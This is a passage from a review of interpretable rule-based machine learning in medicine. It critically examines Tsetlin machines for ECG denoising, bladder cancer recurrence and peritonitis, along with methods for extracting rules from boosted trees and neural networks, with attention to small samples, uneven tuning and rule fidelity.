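IF there are two neighbouring leads, and the ST level is
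   above 0.1 mV in both, THEN suspect a heart attack
```

A strict cut-off is awkward for a network, which learns by making small adjustments and needs to see whether each one helps. Moving the cut-off from 0.10 to 0.11 mV changes nothing for most patients and reverses the answer for a few. A common solution is to replace true and false with a degree of truth between 0 and 1, for example

truth = 1 / (1 + e^−(ST − 0.10)/0.02)

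with the ST level in millivolts. If two neighbouring leads have levels of 0.14 and 0.12 mV, the degrees of truth are 0.88 and 0.73. Multiplying them is one way to represent AND, and gives 0.64. If the second lead had only 0.09 mV, the strict rule would reject the patient outright, but the soft version would give 0.88 × 0.38 = 0.33. The network can take such a near miss into account along with other evidence, and training can adjust the cut-off.

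Fang compared four architectures, including a plain convolutional network and versions with hard and soft rules. According to the dissertation, adding rules improved performance. The system also produces a report that explains each diagnosis using the network's findings on features such as the ST segment.

The report needs checking against the trace, because the network's estimate of an ST segment's level may differ from the measured level. The report covers the whole decision from the features onward if the diagnosis can reach the output only through the rules. But if the network has a second path around them, the report could describe a textbook heart attack while the prediction came mainly from something else.

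Writing the rules is also difficult. Fang describes ECG rules as complex and often challenging even for cardiologists, so a network that included all of them might not be easy to read.

### Estimating noise with Tsetlin machines

Rules that depend on exact voltages need a clean signal. *A Clinically interpretable rule-based algorithm for detection of premature ventricular contractions* (2025) acknowledges that rule-based PVC detectors have a reputation for handling noise poorly. Neural networks can clean an ECG by redrawing it, but Maselli warns that a network might add a normal P wave that the patient did not have and so hide an abnormal rhythm.

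*Safety-Oriented Interpretable ECG Denoising with Regression Tsetlin Machines* (2026) uses three Tsetlin machines to estimate the amount of baseline drift, muscle noise and interference from the power supply. Each machine produces a number instead of a class, and the number rises as more clauses match. The estimates control the strength of conventional filters, which remove noise without redrawing the signal. If an estimate is wrong, the filter may leave noise in or weaken a real wave, but the amount it can remove is limited.

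The researchers tested the system on 1,000 short windows from ten patients who were not in the training data. The signal-to-noise ratio improved by an average of 8.5 decibels, or about sevenfold in terms of power. The filtered signal stayed within the international tolerances for ECG amplitude in four of five noise categories. These results measure signal quality, and it would take a separate test to find out whether doctors or PVC detectors make fewer mistakes with the filtered recordings.

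Reading the clauses helped Maselli develop an earlier version of the system. The clauses relied mainly on how the signal's energy was spread across frequencies, so Maselli removed 95% of the features, and the correlation between the estimated and actual noise rose by 4.2%.

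## Bladder cancer recurrence and peritonitis: wins in small cohorts

The Tsetlin machine came third on the Norwegian allergy records and slightly behind convolutional networks on heartbeats, but it came first in two 2025 studies led from Newcastle University. It finished ahead of XGBoost in a bladder cancer study of 330 patients, and ahead of a neural network in an 82-patient study of peritonitis, an infection of the abdominal lining. Both studies put more effort into tuning the Tsetlin machine than into tuning the other models.

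### Predicting which bladder tumours return

Most bladder cancers have not reached the muscle of the bladder wall when doctors find them. Surgeons remove these tumours through the urethra, but the cancer often comes back, so patients need regular cystoscopies, in which a doctor looks inside the bladder with a camera. Doctors often estimate the risk of recurrence with tables from the European Organisation for Research and Treatment of Cancer (EORTC) that score features such as the number and size of the tumours. These tables predict poorly. Abbas, Shafik and colleagues (2025), in *AI predicting recurrence in non-muscle-invasive bladder cancer*, cite concordance indices of 0.55 to 0.61 for the EORTC tables and a Spanish equivalent.

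Abbas, Soomro and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Based Clinical Rule Discovery for NMIBC Recurrence through Tsetlin Machines*, used records from PHOTO, a trial in 22 British hospitals. The trial compared surgery under blue light, which helps surgeons see tumours, with surgery under white light, and found no significant difference in recurrence (Heer, Lewis and colleagues, 2022, *A Randomized Trial of PHOTOdynamic Surgery in Non-Muscle-Invasive Bladder Cancer*). Abbas and colleagues excluded patients with missing follow-up or incomplete surgical data, leaving 330 of the original 539. Tumours returned within three years in 40% of those remaining. The researchers trained the models on 80% of these patients and tested them on the rest.

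| Model | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Tsetlin machine | 0.80 |
| XGBoost | 0.78 |
| Logistic regression | 0.60 |
| EORTC tables | 0.42 |

These F1 scores are averages of two values, one for patients with a recurrence and one for patients without. A model that predicted "no recurrence" for everyone would score 0.75 on the second group and 0 on the first, for an average of 0.38. The EORTC tables did little better, but they produce a point score, and the paper does not state how many points counted as a predicted recurrence. A different cut-off could have changed the F1 score considerably.

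### A lead of about one patient

The test set contained 66 patients, about 26 of whom had a recurrence. A model that finds 18 of those 26 and raises five false alarms classifies 53 patients correctly, or 80%, and has an average F1 of 0.79. Finding one more recurrence would raise its average F1 to 0.81, so the Tsetlin machine's lead over XGBoost amounts to about one patient.

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n patients is

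√(p(1 − p)/n)

An accuracy of 80% in 66 patients has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 70% to 90%. Both models were tested on the same patients, so a direct comparison depends only on the patients they disagreed about. If they disagreed about ten, one model would have to be right about nine of them for the difference to be significant on a standard test, a lead of eight patients, or 12 percentage points. Detecting a true lead of two points with the usual 80% power would take about 3,000 test patients if the models disagreed about 15% of them.

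Claims based on such small differences are common. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from a 2023 medical imaging conference. More than 80% claimed that a new method outperformed earlier ones, but the median gain in accuracy was one percentage point and the median test set for classification had 500 images. For 86% of the classification papers, Christodoulou and colleagues estimated a more than 5% chance that the claimed winner was not really better.

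The bladder paper is also unclear about where its scores come from. Its methods section describes a single held-out test set, but its results section describes averages over cross-validation folds. If the folds covered all 330 patients, the interval around 80% would narrow to about 76% to 84%, but a two-point lead would still be weak evidence because it would amount to only six or seven patients. It would also be unclear whether the researchers repeated the tuning within each fold. If they didn't, data from some test patients would have influenced the choice of settings.

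Chance is unlikely to explain such a large lead over logistic regression. However, when the same group later studied another bladder cancer trial, logistic regression came within 0.01 AUROC of XGBoost. Its poor result here may therefore be partly due to how the researchers prepared the data or fitted the model.

### Fifty trials against one setting

Abbas and colleagues used an automatic search with 50 trials to choose the Tsetlin machine's number of bins, clauses and training passes, its threshold T and its specificity s. For XGBoost they report a single setting, with 50 trees of depth 5 and a shrinkage factor of 0.1. This is a sensible starting point, but they don't mention trying others.

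Tuning can raise a score by finding settings that suit the problem, which is its purpose, or by picking settings that happened to do well on the patients used to compare them. If 50 settings were all truly 75% accurate and each was measured on a different group of 66 patients, the best would score about 87% by chance. In practice, the inflation would be smaller because settings measured on the same patients make many of the same mistakes.

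The researchers retrained the best version on the whole training set before testing it, which suggests that they kept the test patients out of the search. If so, luck in tuning did not inflate the 0.80. The comparison would still be uneven, because XGBoost might also have improved with 50 trials, and it needed only one more correct prediction to tie. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a set of guidelines for comparing algorithms, recommends giving every method the same tuning budget for this reason.

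For a fair comparison, models need to be tuned the same way, even if they are tuned on the test data. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on image and language tasks. Tuning on the test data inflated the scores, often by less than other sources of noise, and hardly changed the ranking when all the models were tuned that way. Comparing a model tuned on the test data with one tuned on separate data was unfair. Their datasets had thousands of examples, so the inflation could be larger with 66 patients.

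### Overfitting and the limits of prediction

The Tsetlin machine's accuracy levelled off at about 98% on the training patients (about five mistakes among 264) and about 80% on the test patients (about 13 among 66). Given this gap, it must have partly memorised the training set. Abbas and colleagues interpret the results as minimal overfitting because test accuracy stayed steady as training continued, but that shows only that extra training did no harm. The test score already reflects the memorisation. The clauses are a bigger concern, since some of them probably describe a few training patients rather than a general pattern.

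An accuracy of 80% would also be surprisingly good for this disease. The Tsetlin machine's average recall over the two groups was 0.78, which is also the AUROC of its yes-or-no predictions. UroToday's *RECURxNCE-BCa, an Artificial Intelligence-based Tool to Predict Recurrence*, a March 2026 conference report, describes a model trained on 3,797 patients that had a concordance index of 0.64 to 0.67 on 8,862 others. The urologist Jethro Kwong, who presented it, suggested that differences in surgical practice limited its performance. PHOTO recorded the surgeon's grade and the length of the hospital stay, so its data may contain some of the information that model lacked. A lucky test set is at least as plausible an explanation for the Tsetlin machine's higher score.

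Earlier research on this cancer is another reason for caution. *Predicting non-muscle invasive bladder cancer outcomes using artificial intelligence*, a review of 15 studies, found a median cohort of 125 patients and rated only one study as high quality. The median difference between AI and other methods was 10 points in the low-quality studies and 22 in the moderate-quality studies, but only 4 in the high-quality one.

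### Reading the clauses as medicine

The paper prints three clauses, reworded here:

```
C149: hospital stay > 3 days AND more than 3 tumours
      THEN recurrence
C73:  quality-of-life score 0.41 to 0.49 AND surgeon is
      not a consultant THEN recurrence
C63:  surgeon is a consultant THEN no recurrence
```

The settings list 80 clauses, but the number C149 suggests 80 for each of the two classes, or 160 in total.

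The number of tumours in C149 is a known risk factor, but length of stay is not. Abbas and colleagues suggest that a long stay may indicate complications or a difficult operation, or reflect the habits of particular hospitals. A complication might also have both kept a patient in hospital and ruled out a dose of the chemotherapy drug mitomycin C. According to the trial's protocol, *Photodynamic versus white light-guided treatment of non-muscle invasive bladder cancer*, patients received this dose in the bladder soon after surgery unless there was a medical reason against it. In any of these cases, sending patients home sooner would not prevent recurrences.

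The group had already reported hospital stay as a new predictor in *Attention-enabled Explainable AI for Bladder Cancer Recurrence Prediction* (Abbas, Soomro and colleagues, 2025), using a neural network trained on 296 PHOTO patients. The earlier result does not independently confirm the finding, because the patients came from the same trial. Hospital stay is also known only after the operation, so the clause could help to plan follow-up but not surgery.

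Clause C73 is harder to defend. The quality-of-life score, EQ-5D, is 1 for full health, so a patient with a score of 0.35 is worse off than one with 0.45 but does not match the clause. Such a narrow band has no obvious medical reason. The band may come from how the researchers binned the scores, or from a few training patients who happened to fall into it.

Clause C63 reproduces a pattern already known from the trial's own results. UroToday's *Can Experience of Blue Light Cystoscopy Improve a Surgeon's White Light Resection?* reports that recurrence fell as the surgeon's experience increased, under both kinds of light. Abbas and colleagues call this pattern a "bystander effect", but the trial's leader, Rakesh Heer, seems to have used the term for the different idea that working with blue light may improve a surgeon's results under white light. PHOTO randomly assigned patients to a type of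 light, not to a surgeon, so consultants' patients may also have differed from other surgeons' patients.

A hypothetical patient with five tumours, a four-day stay and a consultant surgeon matches both C149 and C63, which vote in opposite directions. Abbas and colleagues rightly warn that no clause is a standalone rule and that doctors should consider the combined vote. In their abstract they describe the model as "ready for real-world adoption", but in their discussion they more sensibly call for larger external cohorts and a prospective study first.

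### Worse tumours with a lower predicted risk

In October 2026 the same group published *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (Abbas, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), a study of 435 patients from 51 hospitals in BOXIT, another British bladder cancer trial. It found a pattern similar to the asthma rule. Tumours returned in 45% of patients whose cancer was confined to the bladder lining (stage Ta) but in only 28% of those whose cancer had grown into the tissue beneath it (T1), the opposite of what doctors expect. The likely reason is that patients with more advanced tumours received more intensive treatment, although the researchers could not test this directly.

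XGBoost learned the reversed pattern. The researchers made one feature worse in each patient's data and checked whether the predicted risk fell. Raising the stage by one level lowered the risk in 74% of cases, and worsening carcinoma in situ, a flat but aggressive form of the cancer, lowered it in 90%. AUROC and calibration did not reveal the problem, nor did a standard SHAP plot of the ten most important features, because stage was not among them. Logistic regression usually learned the same reversal, but its negative weights for stage and carcinoma in situ would have been easy to see.

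The remedy was to constrain XGBoost so that its predicted risk could not fall when any of seven features got worse. The constrained model had an AUROC of 0.723, compared with 0.718 without the constraints and 0.713 for logistic regression, and neither difference was significant. The constraints left stage, grade and carcinoma in situ with almost no effect on the predicted risk, instead of making the model predict a higher risk for advanced tumours.

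PHOTO contains the same reversal, with T1 tumours returning less often than Ta tumours. The Tsetlin machine trained on PHOTO may therefore have clauses that count a more advanced stage as evidence against recurrence. None of the three printed clauses mentions stage, so checking this would require the full list.

The BOXIT study also used a standard sample-size formula. Its 18 predictors would have required 1,454 patients, but 435 patients were enough for only about five. A model with five predictors did just as well, with an AUROC of 0.727. PHOTO had even fewer patients, and the Tsetlin machine could combine its predictors in far more ways. The BOXIT study did not include a Tsetlin machine, so the clauses from PHOTO have still not been tested on other patients.

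### Identifying bacteria from the immune response

Peritoneal dialysis does the work of failing kidneys by running fluid into the abdomen, where a membrane in the body filters waste into the fluid. Bacteria can enter through the catheter and cause peritonitis. A laboratory culture may take several days to identify them, so doctors usually start with antibiotics that work against many kinds of bacteria.

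Tarasyuk, Gorbenko and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of the infecting organism in peritoneal dialysis patients with acute peritonitis*, tried to identify the type of bacteria sooner from the patient's immune response. They used 49 markers, such as cell counts and signalling proteins, in the fluid of 82 patients from one hospital in Cardiff. For each marker, they divided the range between the lowest and highest value into four equal intervals, which gave 196 yes-or-no features. A Tsetlin machine with 20 clauses per class then had to choose among five groups:

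- no bacterial growth in the culture (19 patients)
- Gram-negative bacteria (17)
- streptococci and related bacteria (15)
- coagulase-negative staphylococci, a common and relatively mild cause (21)
- other Gram-positive bacteria (10)

Its average accuracy in five-fold cross-validation was 59.6%, compared with 36.6% for a neural network. Always predicting the largest group would have been right for 26% of patients. The gap between the two models is about 19 of the 82 patients, so it is much less likely to be due to chance than the gap in bladder cancer.

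The network, however, was a weak baseline. Tarasyuk and colleagues gave it 40,000 hidden units to match the Tsetlin machine's 39,200 automata and called this comparable complexity. But an automaton controls only one literal in one clause, while a hidden unit has a separate weight for every marker, so a fully connected network of this size has about 2.2 million parameters. The network was trained on roughly 66 patients in each round. As one would expect, it classified all of them correctly but did badly on new patients.

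An earlier paper on almost the same patients, *Machine-learning algorithms define pathogen-specific local immune fingerprints in peritoneal dialysis patients* (Zhang, Friberg and colleagues, 2017), tuned networks with between 2 and 1,024 hidden units. The largest was about one-fortieth the size of the 2025 network. The paper's best method was a random forest, which used eight markers to separate Gram-negative infections from all other cases with an AUROC of 0.993. Tarasyuk and colleagues mention that random forests had also struggled with the five-way problem, but they did not test random forests or boosted trees alongside the Tsetlin machine.

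The 0.993 is probably too high. Zhang and colleagues copied patients from the smaller group until both groups were equal in size, and they describe doing this during data preparation, before training. With 17 Gram-negative infections and 66 other cases, each Gram-negative patient would appear about four times. If some copies went into training and others into testing, the forest could have classified the test copies correctly by memorising the training ones. Tarasyuk and colleagues avoided this problem by copying patients only within the training part of each fold.

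### Four questions in sequence

The five-way accuracy was too low for clinical use, so the researchers split the problem into four yes-or-no questions and trained a separate Tsetlin machine for each, using 40 markers that are easier to measure. The network had 13,000 hidden units this time. The table's third column gives the accuracy of always predicting the larger group.

| Question | Patients | Larger group | Network | Tsetlin machine |
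|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial growth or none? | 63 / 19 | 76.8% | 81.8% | 92.6% |
| Gram-positive or Gram-negative? | 46 / 17 | 73.0% | 69.9% | 92.1% |
| Streptococcal or other Gram-positive? | 15 / 31 | 67.4% | 71.6% | 93.6% |
| Coagulase-negative staphylococci or other? | 21 / 10 | 67.7% | 67.6% | 100% |

On the second and fourth questions, the network did no better than always predicting the larger group, so beating it is weak evidence that the Tsetlin machine would beat a well-tuned model.

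The researchers chose a different value of s for each question, from 2.4 to 5, to maximise the Tsetlin machine's performance. They had no separate test set, so they seem to have chosen these values using the same patients they scored the model on, which may have inflated its high scores. The perfect result on the last question comes from only 31 patients, so even without this tuning problem, its 95% interval would extend down to about 89%.

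A real patient would have to go through the questions in order. Identifying a coagulase-negative staphylococcus takes four correct answers, and multiplying the four accuracies gives about 80%. That is still far above the 54.9% that a single machine achieved on the five-way problem with the same 40 markers. The simpler questions and the separate tuning probably each explain part of the improvement, but the study cannot show how much.

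The accuracy of 92.1% on the second question also hides an important weakness, because the average recall over the two groups was only 85.8%. Together these figures imply that the machine correctly classified nearly all the Gram-positive infections but only about 12 of the 17 Gram-negative ones. In the 2017 study, 47% of patients with Gram-negative infections died or had to stop this form of dialysis, at least temporarily, within 90 days, compared with 23% of those with Gram-positive infections. A doctor who narrowed the antibiotics based on the machine's prediction could leave some of the more dangerous infections untreated.

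### The immune patterns

Tarasyuk and colleagues draw each clause as a grid with a row for each marker and a square for each interval. Blue means the patient's value must lie in that interval, red means it must not, and white means the interval doesn't matter. For one patient, three of the ten clauses for Gram-negative bacteria matched and none of the ten for Gram-positive bacteria, so the machine predicted a Gram-negative infection. Such a grid is easier to read than a formula with dozens of conditions.

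The researchers then removed markers and clauses that contributed little, which left eight markers and 16 clauses for distinguishing Gram-positive from Gram-negative bacteria. They report that this smaller model classified 60 of the 63 patients correctly (95.2%), including patients it had trained on. The result shows how small the model can become while still describing these patients, but it doesn't measure accuracy on new ones.

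The total cell count and the signalling protein interleukin-6 helped to separate positive cultures from negative ones. Interleukin-18 and surfactant protein D helped to tell Gram-negative from Gram-positive bacteria, and interleukin-17A helped to identify streptococcal infections. Gram-negative bacteria have molecules called lipopolysaccharides in their outer membrane, which the immune system detects through a specific receptor. This is a good reason to expect some difference in the immune response to the two groups, but it does not establish which markers should respond.

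The paper reports that 84.6% of the selected markers had also been among the top markers in 2017. This overlap is weaker support than it seems because the two studies share nearly all their patients. Many markers also rise and fall together, and Zhang and colleagues found that the 49 markers formed five clusters. As with diabetes and metformin, the choice between markers in the same cluster may be nearly arbitrary.

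The researchers took the patterns for each question from the best-performing machine, after finding that at least one of the five folds had no errors. This choice adds further uncertainty, because a perfect fold is only weak evidence for trusting one machine's clauses over another's. For the first question, a fold contains about 16 patients, so a model with 90% accuracy would have about a 64% chance of at least one perfect fold in five.

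### From intervals to strip tests

The Tsetlin machine needs yes-or-no features, which could be an advantage at the bedside. A lateral flow test, the kind of strip used in home tests for pregnancy or COVID-19, shows whether a substance is present, and some newer versions show several levels. A clause such as "interleukin-6 high AND surfactant protein D not low" (an invented example) could be read directly from such a strip, whereas a weighted sum would need exact concentrations. An existing strip test for peritonitis detects interleukin-6 and the enzyme MMP-8.

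Three intervals per marker were about as accurate as four, averaging 93% to 97% on the four questions. Two intervals, which is all a simple strip can show, gave 88% to 97%. But with fewer intervals, the machine needed more markers. To tell Gram-positive from Gram-negative bacteria with 95% accuracy, again counting training patients, it needed 8 markers with four intervals, 16 with three and 20 with two. A strip with 20 lines would be much harder to make and read than the existing two-line test.

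Equal-width intervals also work poorly for markers with a few extreme values. Suppose six patients have levels of 10, 20, 40, 80, 150 and 2,000. Four equal intervals would each be about 500 wide, and five of the six patients would fall into the lowest. Intervals with equal numbers of patients would separate them better.

Both peritonitis papers call for validation in other cohorts. Another hospital would first need cut-offs stated as fixed concentrations, because the current ones depend on the highest and lowest values among the 82 patients in Cardiff. A single new patient with a value outside that range would change the cut-offs.

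## Extracting rules from boosted trees and neural networks

The rule learners in the earlier cases built their rules directly from patient records. The alternative is rule extraction, which means training boosted trees or a neural network first and then deriving rules from the finished model. Researchers do this for three purposes:

- Replacement: the hospital makes its predictions with the extracted rules and no longer needs the original model.
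- Approximation: the original model keeps making the predictions, and the rules are a simplified description of it.
- Proof: software works out which of a patient's characteristics were enough to guarantee the model's prediction.

Rules meant to replace a model have to be accurate on new patients, but they don't have to resemble the model. If the rules are meant to approximate the model, they have to agree with it even where it is wrong. A proof of why the model made a prediction is exact, but it covers only that prediction.

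### From a network's layers to rules

The simplest way to approximate a model is to train an ordinary decision tree on the model's predictions instead of the patients' real outcomes, ignoring the model's inner workings. Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols for Enhanced Interpretability*, did this for neural networks that predicted diabetes in 768 women. Trees with 2 to 12 rules matched the networks' predictions for more than 85% of patients.

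REM-D, which Shams, Dimanov and colleagues describe in *REM* (2021), uses the network's layers and works backwards from the output:

1. It starts with a rule about the output, such as "IF the output for lobular cancer is above 0.5 THEN lobular cancer".
2. It trains a decision tree to predict, from the units in the layer before, when that condition holds. The rule might become "IF unit 4 > 0.3 AND unit 9 <= 0.6 THEN lobular cancer".
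3. It does the same for each new condition, one layer further back, until the rules mention only the patient's own measurements.
4. After each round it deletes impossible rules (age above 65 and below 46) and redundant conditions.

A new patient gets the class with the most matching rules.

The substitution step can produce very many rules, because each condition in a rule may be satisfied in several ways and every combination becomes a separate rule. A rule with five conditions and three ways to satisfy each would turn into 243. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) avoids this by training a tree to recognise when a whole rule holds, directly from the patient's measurements. The paper reports smaller and more accurate rule sets than REM-D's, with far less computing.

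Shams and colleagues tested REM-D on the activity of about 1,000 genes in up to 1,980 patients with breast cancer. One network distinguished ductal from lobular tumours, the two most common types. Another predicted whether a tumour had oestrogen receptors, which helps doctors decide whether hormone therapy is suitable. The last column gives the accuracy of always predicting the more common class.

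| Task | Network | Extracted rules | Agreement | Median number of rules | Common class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ductal or lobular | 88.2% | 88.6% | 88.4% | 137 | 91.3% |
| Oestrogen receptors | 95.7% | 92.1% | 92.6% | 103 | 76.1% |

On the first task, calling every tumour ductal would have been more accurate than either the network or the rules. The network had still learned something, since its AUROC was 0.79, but the paper gives no AUROC for the rules. A decision tree trained directly on the same genes was 87.7% accurate, so there is little evidence that extracting rules from the network helped.

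Shams and colleagues call the rule sets comprehensible, but on the first task the sets ranged from 6 to 240 rules across the five rounds of cross-validation. The set of 6 was nearly as accurate as the set of 240 (88.5% versus 88.8%).

Close to 80% of the lobular rules that mention the gene CDH1 require its activity to be low, which agrees with earlier research on lobular tumours. This is a reassuring check on the network, but it isn't a new finding, because the researchers had added CDH1 to the inputs on the basis of that research.

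### Fidelity

The agreement column in the table shows fidelity, the share of patients for whom the rules and the model make the same prediction. At 95% fidelity, 50 of every 1,000 patients get an explanation that contradicts the model's prediction.

If a model flags 50 of 1,000 patients as high risk, a single rule that classifies everyone as low risk has 95% fidelity, meaning it agrees with the model on 95% of patients, but it doesn't explain why the model flagged the other 50. Researchers should therefore report fidelity separately for the flagged patients.

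Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee high fidelity either. The network and the rules were almost equally accurate at telling ductal from lobular tumours, yet they disagreed on 116 of every 1,000 patients. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right. The figures in the table imply that the network was right for 56 of these patients and the rules for 60. The network and rules for oestrogen receptors disagreed on 74 of every 1,000 patients, and the network was right for 55 of them. Replacing that network with its rules would raise errors from 43 to 79 per 1,000.

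Software can compare the extracted rules' prediction with the original model's for each patient and withhold the explanation when they differ. This check does not answer Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanation, because the rules may reach the same prediction as the model for a different reason.

Perfect fidelity is possible, but the result may be too long to read. *RCProb* (Obregon, 2026) reviews one method, the born-again tree, that condenses an ensemble of trees into a single tree that makes the same predictions. Suppose an ensemble has nine trees, each with one yes-or-no split on a different variable, and predicts by majority vote. A single tree that always gives the same answer needs 252 leaves.

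Another shortcut is to show the doctor selected rules from the model itself. *Boosted Random Forests for Predicting Treatment Failure of Chemotherapy Regimens* (2025) describes a system that discards every tree that disagrees with the final prediction and gives oncologists the strongest rules from the rest. On average, only 15 of the 25 trees agreed with the prediction, so the oncologist never sees the evidence from the other ten.

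Extracted rules often come with a probability, and fidelity does not measure whether that probability is right. An extraction program tries many rules and keeps those that look best, which favours small groups with extreme results. A rule that covers five patients, all with a recurrence, would get a probability of 100%. A common correction adds one imaginary patient to each class, giving (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 86%. Obregon instead relies more on the original model's estimates when a rule covers few patients. On 23 datasets, this method reduced the penalty for confident wrong probabilities by a median of 62.5% for rules from boosted trees, compared with an earlier program, RuleCOSI+. It also used 38.5% fewer rules, with no detectable change in F1.

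### Proving a prediction of sudden death

Chagas disease is a parasitic infection, common in Latin America, that can damage the heart and cause sudden death. *Reliable XAI Explanations in Sudden Cardiac Death Prediction for Chagas Cardiomyopathy* (Chagas, Viana and colleagues, 2026) used records from a hospital in Rio de Janeiro. The study excluded patients with severe heart damage, who already qualified for preventive treatment. Of the remaining 120 patients, 19 died suddenly.

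An XGBoost model with 20 features had an accuracy of 95%, a recall of 95% and an AUROC of 0.95 in cross-validation. It found about 18 of the 19 deaths, and with so few deaths, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from roughly 74% to almost 100%. The researchers seem to have chosen the features and settings using the same patients they tested the model on, so the scores are probably too high.

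To explain a prediction, their software writes every path through every tree as a logical formula. This fictitious model has three small trees and predicts high risk when the total is above zero:

```
Tree 1: +1.2 if extra beats >= 5,000 a day, otherwise -0.8
Tree 2: +0.9 if left ventricle >= 5.5 cm,   otherwise -1.0
Tree 3: +0.4 if earlier stroke,             otherwise -0.3
```

A patient with 11,000 extra beats, a ventricle of 5.8 cm and no stroke scores 1.2 + 0.9 − 0.3 = 1.8. The software now tries to remove each feature from the explanation by letting it take any value:

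- Without the stroke history, the total is still at least 1.8, so the explanation doesn't need it.
- Without the ventricle size as well, the total could fall to 1.2 − 1.0 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the ventricle stays.
- Without the number of extra beats, the total could fall to −0.8 + 0.9 − 0.3 = −0.2, so the beats stay.

The explanation therefore consists of the number of beats and the size of the ventricle. With those two values fixed, the prediction stays the same whatever the patient's stroke history.

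In a real model the same feature appears in many trees, and the lowest scores in different trees may require contradictory values. A program called a solver must search for a combination that is possible and reverses the prediction. If none exists, the feature can be removed. According to *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), this problem is NP-hard for ensembles of trees, so no known method is fast in every case, but fast methods exist for single trees and rule lists. The Chagas model was small enough that the process took less than half a second per patient.

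Removing features in a different order can produce a different, equally valid explanation. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes explanations like these, from which nothing more can be removed, from those with the fewest possible features, which are harder to compute.

Chagas and colleagues compared their proofs with two heuristic methods, Anchors and LIME. Anchors searches by trial for a short rule under which the prediction usually stays the same, and LIME fits a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour near one patient. For each explanation, they held the features it used constant, varied the others at random 100 times and counted how often the prediction stayed the same.

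| Method | Features, high risk | Features, low risk | Prediction unchanged, high risk | Prediction unchanged, low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical proof | 3.9 | 6.3 | 100% | 100% |
| Anchors | 3.6 | 2.0 | 74.3% | 84.7% |
| LIME | 10 | 10 | 97.8% | 98.8% |

The proofs score 100% by construction, so the test is informative only about how far the other methods fell short. For high-risk patients, Anchors gave explanations of nearly the same length as the proofs, but about a quarter of the random changes reversed the prediction. The test is less fair to LIME, which was not designed to find a sufficient set of features and whose explanations were fixed at ten features.

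One high-risk explanation lists a left atrial diameter of 4.5, a left ventricular measurement of 5.8 and 11,094 extra beats. The proof covers only patients with exactly these values, so a doctor can't use it as a rule for someone with 9,000 extra beats. Under the definition in *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026), it also guarantees only the predicted class, so changing the other features could lower the predicted risk from 95% to 51% without breaking the guarantee.

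Proving that a model follows a rule does not show that the rule is true of the disease. A thyroid test, TSH, appears in 87 of the 120 explanations. Amiodarone, a drug for dangerous heart rhythms, often disturbs the thyroid, so the test may partly indicate who was taking the drug. This is only a guess, but a cardiologist should consider such questions, and the researchers have left expert evaluation to future work.

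### Rules found through an embedding

*From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues, September 2026) presents a way to find replacement rules with a neural network. The network, a transformer, turns each patient's record into an embedding of 16 to 128 numbers. A decision tree then finds rules in these numbers, but a doctor can't interpret rules such as "z₅ > 0.44 AND z₁₁ <= −0.21 THEN diabetic".

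To translate a rule, the method picks the five clinical features that most influence those numbers. It then trains a small tree on those features to recognise the patients who match the original rule. The rule above became "glucose > 127.5 AND body mass index > 29.8 THEN diabetic".

The researchers tested 80 rules on six datasets, one of which is about income, not health. The translated rules scored 0.14 higher on average than rules from a tree trained directly on the raw features.

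| Dataset | People | Raw-feature rules | Embedding rules | Translated rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in Pima women | 768 | 0.623 | 0.610 | 0.779 |
| Heart disease | 303 | 0.675 | 0.985 | 0.717 |
| Severity of adrenoleukodystrophy | 184 | 0.986 | 0.863 | 0.862 |
| Income | 48,842 | 0.618 | 0.589 | 0.734 |
| Diabetes in a telephone survey | 253,680 | 0.532 | 0.549 | 0.758 |
| Readmission with diabetes | 101,766 | 0.537 | 0.526 | 0.753 |

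These are AUROCs of single yes-or-no rules, so each is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Scoring each rule separately puts rules from a larger tree at a disadvantage. Suppose a tree has four rules for diabetes, and each finds a different quarter of the diabetic patients and wrongly flags a different 3% of the others. Each rule alone scores (0.25 + 0.97)/2 = 0.61, but together they score (1.00 + 0.88)/2 = 0.94. A two-condition tree trained directly on the outcomes with the same settings would be a fairer baseline, but the study doesn't include one.

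The translated rules also outscored the embedding rules they came from in 67 of 80 cases. A perfect translation would have matched the same patients and had the same score, so the improvement came from matching different patients. The translated rules may still be good replacements, but they don't faithfully explain the network.

Some of the scores look doubtful when compared with those of full models. On the Pima data, the neural networks that Sirocchi and colleagues trained scored 0.72 and 0.75 on the same measure, averaged over 100 test folds. The translated diabetes rule, which has only two conditions, scored 0.83, but on a single test set of about 154 women, where chance alone could easily move the result by 0.05. The rule is also almost identical to a public health guideline that puts people with a glucose of at least 126 and a body mass index of at least 30 at high risk, so finding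 it did not require a transformer. The network that scored 0.75 used this guideline in its training, while the other learned from the data alone.

Some translated rules for income and the diabetes survey scored between 0.94 and 0.98, which is hard to believe for rules with only two conditions. The scores may be this high because the researchers measured how well the rules identified people who matched the embedding rule, although the paper says they used the real outcomes.

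The printed heart rule is even odder, because it predicts disease when the maximum heart rate is above 149 and ST depression is at most 1.4. Reaching a high heart rate during exercise with little ST depression usually suggests a healthier heart, so the labels in the data may have been reversed. The rule is short enough for a reader to notice the error, but the paper lists both variables as well-recognised signs of cardiac risk without mentioning whether high or low values indicate risk.

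### When extraction beats learning rules directly

*Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* (2024) made a more even comparison on ten public datasets, including heart disease and mammography, tuning every method for both accuracy and a small number of rules. RuleCOSI+ extracted an average of 3.0 rules from XGBoost, with an AUROC of 0.802. A decision tree trained directly on the data had 3.4 rules and an AUROC of 0.779.

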